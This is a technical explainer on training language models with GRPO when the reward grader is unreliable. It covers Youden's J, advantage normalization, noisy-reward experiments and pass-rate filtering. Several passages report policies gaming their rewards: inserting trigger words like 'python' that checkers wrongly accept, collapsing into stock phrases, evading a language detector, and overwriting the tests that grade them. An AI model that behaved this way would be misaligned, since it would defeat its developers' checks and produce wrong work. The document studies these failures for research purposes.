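# Restricting or reweighting reinforcement learning on prompts with an unreliable reward

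## How a reward trains a language model, and what changes when it is near chance

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable. This stage normally follows two others, in which the model learns to predict text and then to follow instructions by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each response, so it can be used without examples to imitate. On some prompts, though, the score separates good responses from bad ones little better than a coin flip would. Developers can leave such prompts out of training, reduce their influence, or pay for a better score. Leaving them out is cheapest, but they are often the hardest prompts, where the model may have the most to learn.

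### Where the reward comes from

The model being trained is the *policy*, and whatever assigns the reward is the *grader*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the older recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a *reward model* to them. Finally, they optimize the policy against the reward model's scores. To fit the reward model, developers usually assume that a person prefers response a to response b with probability σ(score of a − score of b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when a scores 2 points higher.

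The newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a *checker*, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs the policy's code against tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A third kind of grader is an *AI judge*, a language model prompted to score a response or choose between two.

Checkers take little compute and look objective, but they make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these mistakes. Rule-based maths checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they recognize only 86 to 93% of right answers, and on general-science questions only 35 to 58%. The right answers they miss are often written in unexpected notation.

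### The group-relative advantage

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, compares responses with each other. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the grader scores them all, and each response receives an *advantage*:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take eight responses, of which the checker accepts two. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each accepted response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each rejected one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The optimizer then raises the probability of every token in the accepted responses and lowers it in the rejected ones, in proportion to these numbers. (GRPO also clips the update when a token's probability has already moved far, and the standard version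 adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.)

If the checker accepts only one of the eight responses, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If it accepts four, those four get +1 and the others get −1. If it accepts all eight or none, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that step. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

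Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division to remove this bias. But a prompt on which only one response out of many found the answer then has less influence on the policy. A developer may especially want the policy to learn from such a success, if it is real.

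### False positives, false negatives and J

A grader that accepts or rejects can err in two ways. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is 1 − FNR. Youden's index combines them:

J = TPR − FPR = 1 − FNR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often, whether it accepts 5% of all responses or 95%. If J is negative, the grader accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones.

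Now let p be the true pass rate, the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that are correct. The grader accepts a fraction TPR of the correct ones and a fraction FPR of the rest:

observed pass rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + J × p

Suppose the grader accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, so J = 0.5. If the policy solves a prompt one time in ten, the observed pass rate is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The prompt looks moderately difficult, and most of the accepted responses are wrong.

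The same quantities determine how strongly training favours correct responses. A correct response has an expected reward of TPR and an incorrect one has FPR, so the difference is J. Subtracting the group mean lowers both by the same amount and leaves the difference alone. Division by the standard deviation then gives the result that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive:

expected advantage gap = J / σᵣ, where σᵣ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the observed pass rate

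The formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the grader's whole distribution of rewards. A group of eight gives noisy estimates of both, so the gap is only approximate.

Noise shrinks the gap more on hard prompts than J alone suggests. With a perfect grader and p = 0.1, σᵣ is 0.3 and the gap is 3.33. With the grader from the example, σᵣ rises to 0.48 and the gap falls to 1.05, less than a third of its former size. At p = 0.5, the same grader only halves the gap, from 2 to 1. The loss is larger on hard prompts because σᵣ is small when successes are rare and all failures score zero, and false positives raise it.

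### What happens at J = 0

When J is zero, the gap is also zero. The reward then carries no information about which response is correct, so each response is equally likely to score above the group mean, and the expected update is zero. Rad and colleagues call this neutral drift. It separates learning, when J is positive, from unlearning, when J is negative, and their coding experiments show the same boundary.

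Even when the expected update is zero, individual updates can still be large. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the squared advantages in any group with mixed rewards average 1, whether those rewards are accurate or random. If the policy never solves a prompt, an exact checker rejects all eight responses and the prompt has no effect. A grader that accepts each response with 50% probability produces a mixed group 99% of the time, and one that accepts each response with 10% probability does so 57% of the time. In each mixed group, the optimizer makes some wrong responses more likely and others less likely. Averaging over a batch of prompts reduces this noise, but GRPO has no built-in way to give these prompts less weight.

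This is easier to miss with continuous rewards, because the raw numbers can look too small to matter. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents that receive a small bonus on top of the reward for succeeding at a task. The bonus can change an attempt's total reward only slightly. But when every attempt in a group fails, the bonus can account for most of the remaining differences in reward, and normalization scales those differences up to the usual size. In an implementation that normalized over individual steps, the advantages in such groups reached 5 to 9 in either direction. The same problem can arise when a reward model scores eight equally wrong answers, since it will rarely give them identical scores.

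The J = 0 prediction does not always hold in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Two proposed explanations are that GRPO's clipping amplifies tendencies the model already had, and that the model's training data included the benchmark's problems.

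### Why prompt-level penalties and weights cancel

A developer who distrusts the grader on some prompt might subtract a penalty from all its rewards, or multiply them all by a small weight. Under GRPO neither does anything. Replace every reward r in the group by a × r + b, with a positive. The mean becomes a × mean + b, and the standard deviation becomes a × standard deviation. Then

A′ = (a × r + b − a × mean − b) / (a × standard deviation) = A

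In the group with two accepted responses, subtracting a penalty of 0.5 changes the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, but the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. Multiplying the rewards by a weight of 0.1 changes them to 0.1 and 0, and the advantages again stay the same. A weight of exactly zero removes the prompt, but every weight above zero gives the same advantages unless it shrinks the rewards to near the size of the tiny constant in the denominator.

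*SetGRPO* (2026) tested this directly by applying four such transformations to stored groups of responses while holding the policy fixed. It found no systematic change in the training coefficients. Negative scaling would change them, since it reverses the ranking of the responses.

Applying the weight to the advantage A after normalization avoids the cancellation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) addresses this problem in a method that uses binary rewards to give prompts different emphasis. It multiplies the advantages by the prompt's weight, which scales that prompt's contribution to the clipped GRPO loss and its gradient by the same weight. In the worked example, a weight of 0.1 applied after normalization gives advantages of 0.17 and −0.06. Gupta and Joshi note that corrections for known grader error rates are also applied after normalization, for the same reason.

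In both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a constant penalty cancels if a developer subtracts it from the rewards before the algorithm subtracts their mean. A multiplicative weight does not cancel in Dr. GRPO, which never divides by the standard deviation. Penalties that differ between responses to the same prompt still have an effect in both methods, because they change how the responses compare.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that preference data determine a reward model only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to every score on one prompt leaves the predicted human choices unchanged, so losing such a shift removes no meaningful information. A score of 3 on one prompt therefore need not mean the same quality as a score of 3 on another, which complicates any method that selects prompts by their raw scores.

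### Hard prompts and unreliable prompts

A prompt is *hard* if the current policy has a low true pass rate on it, and *unreliable* if the grader's J on it is near or below zero. Hardness depends on the policy and the prompt, while unreliability also depends on the grader.

A prompt can be hard for the policy and still have a reliable reward. For example, the policy may fail a competition problem 95 times in 100, but if the answer is an integer, checking it is trivial. An easy prompt can also have an unreliable reward, as when the policy always answers correctly but the checker mishandles the units.

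The observed pass rate alone doesn't show whether the accepted responses are correct. If the grader accepts 10% of responses, the policy may be solving a hard problem one time in ten under a perfect checker, or failing every time under a grader with a 10% false positive rate. GRPO gives the rare accepted response a large advantage in both cases, but this is warranted only in the first, because in the second the response is a mistake. If the true pass rate is zero, even a perfect grader can't help, because there is no correct response for the update to reinforce.

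*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the two overlap for AI judges that see a problem and a response but no reference answer. The study used 15 models both to write and to judge solutions to maths, knowledge and reasoning problems with known answers. It defined a problem's difficulty as the average pass rate over all the models, with 64 attempts each, and split the problems into quartiles by difficulty.

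With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quartile and 0.6% in the easiest, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. So even if it had never accepted a wrong answer, its J on the hardest quartile could not have exceeded 0.51. The cause seems to be that the judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own answers were often wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

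False positives, by contrast, showed no clear trend with difficulty for ordinary instruction-tuned judges. How often these judges caught a wrong response depended on which model had written it. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, whose mistakes appeared in coherent arguments. This is a bad sign for training, which is meant to make the policy stronger. Two judges that reasoned at length before their verdict did catch more errors on easier problems, so for them difficulty increased both false positives and false negatives.

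The study also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off near 0.65 (J = 0.3) as judges became more capable. On hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, it fell below 0.5, so J was negative. A judge that reliably picks the wrong option rejects every correct response and accepts the incorrect responses that share its mistake.

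These measurements come from fixed sets of responses, outside reinforcement learning, and judges have improved since. The overlap they show is specific to graders that must work out the answer. Comparing an answer with a trusted reference number is no harder when the problem is harder. Code may be an exception, since Rad and colleagues expect test suites to cover less as programming tasks get more difficult. Rule-based failures also cluster by prompt. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight responses to the same prompt (0 would mean independent failures and 1 identical ones), though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

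### Near chance for which grader?

Replacing the grader can make a prompt's reward reliable without changing the prompt or the policy. RM-Bench, a test for graders, illustrates this with 1,327 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety, each with correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. In its hard subset, the incorrect response is always longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one. A grader must choose the better response, so guessing scores 50%. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the incorrect response.

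Xu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 46.6% on this subset for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of 2024, and measured 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as judge. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a standard preference dataset and measured 42.4%. Reweighting the training pairs raised this to 56.6% but lowered accuracy on the easy subset, where style and correctness agree, from 87.6% to 73.6%. They also reproduce a score of 93.5% from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for a reward model with only 8 billion parameters trained on a far larger and more carefully selected set of preferences.

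For a choice between two responses, the counterpart of J is 2 × accuracy − 1:

| Grader | Accuracy on the hard subset | 2 × accuracy − 1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B reward model | 42.4% | −0.15 | Wang and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | −0.07 | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training pairs | 56.6% | 0.13 | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 78.9% | 0.58 | Xu and colleagues |
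| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 93.5% | 0.87 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

The easy and hard subsets of RM-Bench contain the same prompts and differ only in how response styles are paired, so "hard" does not mean a low pass rate. A reward model can therefore be reliable on a prompt while the policy's responses are similar in style, then become misleading once the policy starts producing longer answers and bullet points. Accuracy on the hard subset can also vary widely between types of prompt, which an average does not show. In one run of the Gemma model before reweighting, it was 17.8% for maths and 96.7% for harmful requests that the model should refuse.

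An AI judge that scores well on benchmarks can still be a poor source of reward in training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three preference benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily under both, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of actual ability. A policy can learn during training to produce the particular responses that the judge gets wrong, and a benchmark's fixed set of responses may include few of them.

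Developers can respond to a near-chance grader in several ways. The simplest is to drop prompts whose observed pass rate is near zero or one, which saves compute but cannot by itself distinguish hard prompts from unreliably graded ones. With a reward model, they can drop prompts or individual responses whose scores are in a range where the model ranks poorly. They can also subtract an estimate of the grader's uncertainty from each reward, if the estimate varies between responses to the same prompt. If they can estimate the grader's error rates, they can correct or reweight the advantages after normalization. They can let the grader abstain from doubtful comparisons, or send those comparisons to a stronger judge. If an exact checker works on only some prompts, they can use it there and a learned reward for the rest.

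## Experiments that put errors into the reward

Some reward errors only slow training, while others leave the policy worse than it was before training, so a developer does not need to intervene on every prompt with an imperfect reward. To tell the two kinds of error apart, researchers usually take a task with a reliable checker, add controlled errors to its outputs, train on the resulting rewards, and test the policy with the original checker.

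### An equation for the share of bad responses

Rad and colleagues first worked out what random errors should do. Take one prompt, and let b be the share of the policy's responses that are incorrect, so b = 1 − p. A single adjustable number z sets b through the logistic function. GRPO's expected push on z is proportional to the advantage gap J / σᵣ times b(1 − b), because an update can contrast good and bad responses only when both occur. A small change in z then changes b by b(1 − b) times as much, which is the slope of the logistic function. With η as the learning rate, this gives

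db/dt = −η × (J / σᵣ) × b²(1 − b)²

The full version allows several kinds of good and bad response, which multiplies the right-hand side by a positive factor.

Only J can be negative here, so its sign determines whether the policy learns or unlearns. The value of b falls towards 0 when J is positive, stays level when J is zero and rises towards 1 when J is negative. In this model, errors that leave J positive change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

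Hard prompts also improve slowly under this equation. With a perfect grader, the speed is η × [b(1 − b)]^1.5, which is highest at a pass rate of 50%. It is 4.6 times lower at 10% and 127 times lower at 1%.

Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb, that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, is too optimistic for hard prompts. At a pass rate of 10%, the grader in the earlier example, which also has J = 0.5, slows learning by a factor of 3.2.

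### The test on code generation

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with responses in groups of eight, making two passes over 10,239 Python problems (1,410 steps). They flipped the verdict on each response independently, at fixed rates, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
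|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. At J = −0.1 the policy lost almost all of its performance. Some of that loss may be a side effect of the length limit, because failing policies may write responses that exceed it, and the software scores those as zero. Two passes were too few to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

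The two rows at J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, so false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their convergence rates, but those rates suggest the opposite. Late in training, the share of bad responses shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t with them.

Conditions at the start of training explain the result better. At a pass rate of 12.8%, J / σᵣ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because false positives inflate σᵣ. With groups of eight, the figures fall to about 0.75 and 0.60. The first falls more because nearly three quarters of the groups with only false negatives contain no accepted response. At these error rates, the order reverses once the pass rate exceeds 50%, so false positives are the more harmful error on hard prompts in particular.

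### How much random noise training tolerates

Other experiments found even more tolerance of reward errors, though not for every model. Lv and colleagues (2025) inverted the rewards on a random 40% of maths questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. J is −1 on the inverted questions and 1 on the others, so the average was 0.2. When half the questions were inverted, the average was zero and the policy did not learn.

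Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the reward on 30% of the questions. The average J in that setting is 0.4, for which the equation predicts slower learning at worst. Qwen's tolerance is therefore weak evidence about how much error another model can withstand.

It also matters whether the errors fall on whole groups or on single responses. Plesner and colleagues (2026) trained on code and flipped verdicts both ways. In Gupta and Joshi's account, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping just 10% of individual responses cost 3.0 to 4.7 points. (Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, cite the same study for a loss of under one point at up to 20% noise.)

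This may be because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses. If all eight responses to a hard prompt are wrong, flipping the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the policy is unaffected. Flipping verdicts individually marks some of the wrong responses as correct, and the optimizer reinforces them. Most of the harm from individual flips may therefore come from prompts that the policy cannot yet solve.

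Training with an actual grader gave worse results than training with these random flips. In the same study, the policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model as the grader and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

### Labels that repeat the policy's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. On a prompt with such a label, the checker rejects every correct response and accepts one common wrong answer, so J equals minus the false positive rate. Gupta and Joshi report that, compared with training on correct labels, scores on five maths benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. The trained policy also scored below the untrained model when each had several attempts per problem.

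The loss was only 9.8 points partly because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were actually right. In those cases, either the original answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 2,048 training prompts. To corrupt a label, the experimenters drew 96 responses to the prompt from the model and replaced the correct answer with the most frequent wrong one. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all labels were corrupt. Llama models reached high training rewards but generalized worse, which suggests they had fitted the wrong answers.

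### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and *systematic* if its probability also depends on the prompt or on a feature of the response, such as its format. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They generated the problems automatically, so they always knew the right answer. They trained two models for 500 steps. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems.

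| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in the usual LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
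| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little harm, because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. Policies can adapt this way only if some correct response can pass, so a policy learns nothing in a domain where the checker rejects everything.

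Policies learned to exploit the false positives, but the effects differed between the two keywords. A policy that learned to write "Certainly" put it in front of mostly correct reasoning. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every reward was 1, so the advantages vanished and improvement stopped. A policy that learned to write "python" also began to write Python-like code, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response gave −33.0534. Even with 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen policy trained this way solved only 4.0% of problems, against 86.2% for the untrained model.

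Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage that responses containing it would get from a perfect checker. A negative value means that such responses are worse than average. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
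|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. With the trigger "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt. Rare triggers with a negative advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. Triggers with a positive advantage led to a plateau.

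The average error rate before training does not predict these results. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer, the initial false positive rate fell but the policies ended up worse. The outcome also depends on how consistently a trigger is rewarded. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, training was almost normal. A correct answer is always rewarded, so a policy that is right more than half the time scores better without the keyword.

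Occasionally using an accurate reward can also limit the damage. With the true checker on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on half of the steps. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Policies find such triggers in real graders without help from the experimenter. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the AI judge too readily accepted generic openings, and 94% of responses became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

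### Leaky tests that inflated only the training reward

Not every systematic false positive leads to this. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of programming problems. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems with either the original or the extended tests as the reward, for 400 steps with five random seeds each.

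Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extended tests. On held-out problems scored with the extended tests, the two policies differed by 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Of the programs counted as falsely rewarded, 47.57% were actually wrong. The rest failed the extended tests for other reasons, such as defects in those tests.

These errors seem to have come from the base model. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the policy was not learning to produce more such programs. Zhang examined 11 problems with persistent errors. On 9 of them, the characteristic mistake was at least as common before training as after it among programs that the original tests accepted.

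This makes the errors easy to locate in advance. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards given during training. A developer with a stricter grader can run the same check on a sample of prompts.

The small average effect is weak evidence about hard prompts. On held-out problems where this check had found leaks, the policy trained on the extended tests did 1.60 points better, but that analysis was exploratory and the result did not clearly replicate in two other model families. There was no difference in the leakiest band, but the untrained model had never solved 17 of those 20 problems, so training had little chance to help or harm. The models were also small and the training runs were short, although doubling the length of training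 did not increase the errors.

### One wrong answer accepted on many prompts

A wrong program that passes weak tests usually does so on one problem, while the word "python" earned a reward on every prompt. Li and colleagues isolated this difference with a tiny transformer that multiplies single digits. On each of 64 prompts, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer without changing the overall false positive rate.

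Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability on answers the reward accepted, averaged across prompts. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each prompt had its own wrong answer. When all 64 prompts had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, and accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.4% with separate wrong answers. Those runs used exact gradients and the Adam optimizer. The 16.0% averages ten seeds whose results varied widely, so the rise from 12.8% is within the margin of error. With sampled GRPO, the rise was clear, at 66 percentage points.

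The cause is that all prompts train the same model weights. Training on a prompt where the reward accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more probable on every prompt, and training on one where the reward rejects it makes it less probable. The size of each effect is proportional to how often the policy gives the answer on the training prompt. In a simplified analysis, the shared wrong answer gains on the correct one when the fraction of its probability that falls on prompts where it is accepted, weighted by how strongly the prompts influence each other, exceeds the policy's average pass rate. When Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the model, the number of prompts sharing the answer no longer mattered.

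They also compared two repairs to a checker, each of which removed the same number of errors. Removing the one wrong answer shared by all prompts gave 8 points higher accuracy than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate. The setting is far from a real language model, and the experimenters planted the wrong answers during earlier training. Still, the result fits both the harmless leaks in Zhang's experiment and the collapse with "python", and it suggests that a few unreliable prompts with unrelated errors are less dangerous than many prompts whose grader makes the same error.

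### Reward errors that are harmless or useful

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, approach the question from theory. They study policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, for a single prompt with exact gradients and a simplified policy. If responses do not influence each other, the score z(y) that determines a response's probability π(y) changes at the rate

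dz(y)/dt = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where r(y) is the response's reward and V is the policy's average reward. Two kinds of error are harmless under this rule. A wrong reward below V attracts no probability, so it rarely matters unless the response is the best one available. A wrong reward for a very improbable response also has little effect, because π(y) multiplies it. The second guarantee covers a limited training time, and the longer the training, the more improbable the response must be.

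An error in the reward can even help. Suppose a mediocre response has a probability of 10% and an advantage of 0.5, while the best response has a probability of 0.1% and an advantage of 1. The mediocre response's score then grows 50 times faster. The policy can concentrate on it and stall, and the delay grows without limit as the best response becomes rarer. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a low reward prevents this. By the same reasoning, a middling reward for a bad response can do harm even when it is lower than the reward for the best response.

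This problem is worst on hard prompts, where correct responses are rare by definition. Hard prompts also offer little protection from false positives, because with rewards of 0 and 1, any accepted response in a group that also contains rejected ones scores above the group's average, however wrong it is.

Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward scheme gave the policy partial credit, 0.5 for each instruction it followed, and a stricter one gave it 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

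They also adjusted the usual accuracy score for reward models to ignore errors that are harmless according to the theory. Across 13 reward models and four policies, the adjusted score was typically a better predictor of the policy's improvement, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a reward model's mistakes how much harm they will do in training.

### Gains from random rewards on Qwen models

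Much of this evidence is hard to interpret because, as the previous section described, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 almost as much as correct ones. If a model improves even with random rewards, its improvement with noisy rewards doesn't show that it learned from them.

Memorization is one possible explanation for the gains from random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B can complete 3.8%. Those gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

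Memorization may not be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that both models it tested improved on some logic tasks under random rewards, and concluded that tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well a model already handles the task. Gupta and Joshi cite another study that found such gains in models outside the Qwen family.

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The results on MATH-500, including Lv and colleagues' finding that training tolerates inverted rewards on 40% of questions, are the most at risk of depending on that choice of model. The risk is lower for Rad and colleagues' code experiment, because it includes a run at J = 0, which gained only 0.6 points. It is also lower for the arithmetic experiments, because their problems were newly generated.

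### What decides the outcome

Gupta and Joshi attribute the differences between studies to the kind of error, the policy's prior (what it already tends to do), the training budget, and regularization. A grader's accuracy only roughly predicts whether training will help. In one study they cite, training made the policy worse when graders were at most 81% accurate and improved it when they were at least 92% accurate.

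The policy's prior determines whether it ever finds an exploitable error. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the word, and it trained normally. In another experiment in the survey, the policy could overwrite the tests that graded it. Six models first imitated examples, 1.2% of which contained this cheat. Two Qwen models were cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The other four cheated little or not at all, including Llama-3.1-8B, even though it had collapsed under random noise that Qwen tolerated.

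If the number of training steps is fixed, a policy that learns more slowly ends with a lower score. With a penalty for drifting from the reference model, even further training can't make up the difference, because b in Rad and colleagues' equation then settles at a level that depends on J. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trained with such a penalty, a fixed budget and no clipping, and random reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

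If errors are close to random and J is clearly positive, it is often reasonable to keep the prompt and train longer, though less so for hard prompts with many false positives. More training cannot help if J is near zero or negative. Exploitable errors warrant intervention even when they are rare at first, especially if the same trigger works on many prompts.

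## Dropping prompts by pass rate: online difficulty filtering

The most common prompt filter drops prompts when the grader accepts too high or too low a share of the responses. Developers use it mainly to avoid wasting compute on prompts that are too easy or too hard to learn from. It often does this well with an exact checker, but it doesn't measure the grader's accuracy, so with an unreliable grader it can favour the prompts from which the policy learns least.

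### How the filter works

The online version runs inside the training loop:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The grader scores them, which gives the observed pass rate.
3. If the rate lies in a chosen band, the prompt and its responses enter the training batch. Otherwise the software discards them.
4. The software draws more prompts until the batch is full, then updates the policy.

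The widest useful band excludes only pass rates of exactly 0 and 1. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this dynamic sampling in *DAPO*, a modified version of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Groups with identical rewards would not affect the update anyway, so the benefit comes from refilling the batch with other prompts. As training went on, the policy fully solved more prompts, which left fewer useful ones in each batch and made the updates noisier.

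Narrower bands also drop prompts that would have affected the update. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a pass-rate band of 0.25 to 0.75, which means between 4 and 12 accepted responses out of 16. A dropped prompt can return once the policy has changed.

Offline filtering measures the pass rates once, before training. Lambert describes the usual practice as sampling perhaps 16 responses per prompt from the starting model and keeping the problems that it solves 20 to 80% of the time. Phi-4, Skywork OR-1 and several other reasoning models of 2025 used some form of this. Offline filtering is simpler than online filtering, but its measurements go out of date as the policy improves. The recipe in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) compromises by filtering the data again between major training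 stages, using the current policy.

### Why the band centres on one half

Suppose an exact checker gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is p. Since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, the mean squared reward is also p, so

variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of a pass/fail reward is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is largest at a pass rate of 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%.

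The variance matters because it determines how strongly a prompt pushes the policy. If a share p of the responses are correct, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each correct response has an advantage of 1 − p and each incorrect one has an advantage of −p. Averaged over all responses, the upward push from the correct ones is p(1 − p), and the downward push from the incorrect ones is the same size. Dividing by the standard deviation changes this to √(p(1 − p)), which also peaks at one half but falls more slowly. At a pass rate of 10%, the push is 60% of its maximum with the division and 36% without it.

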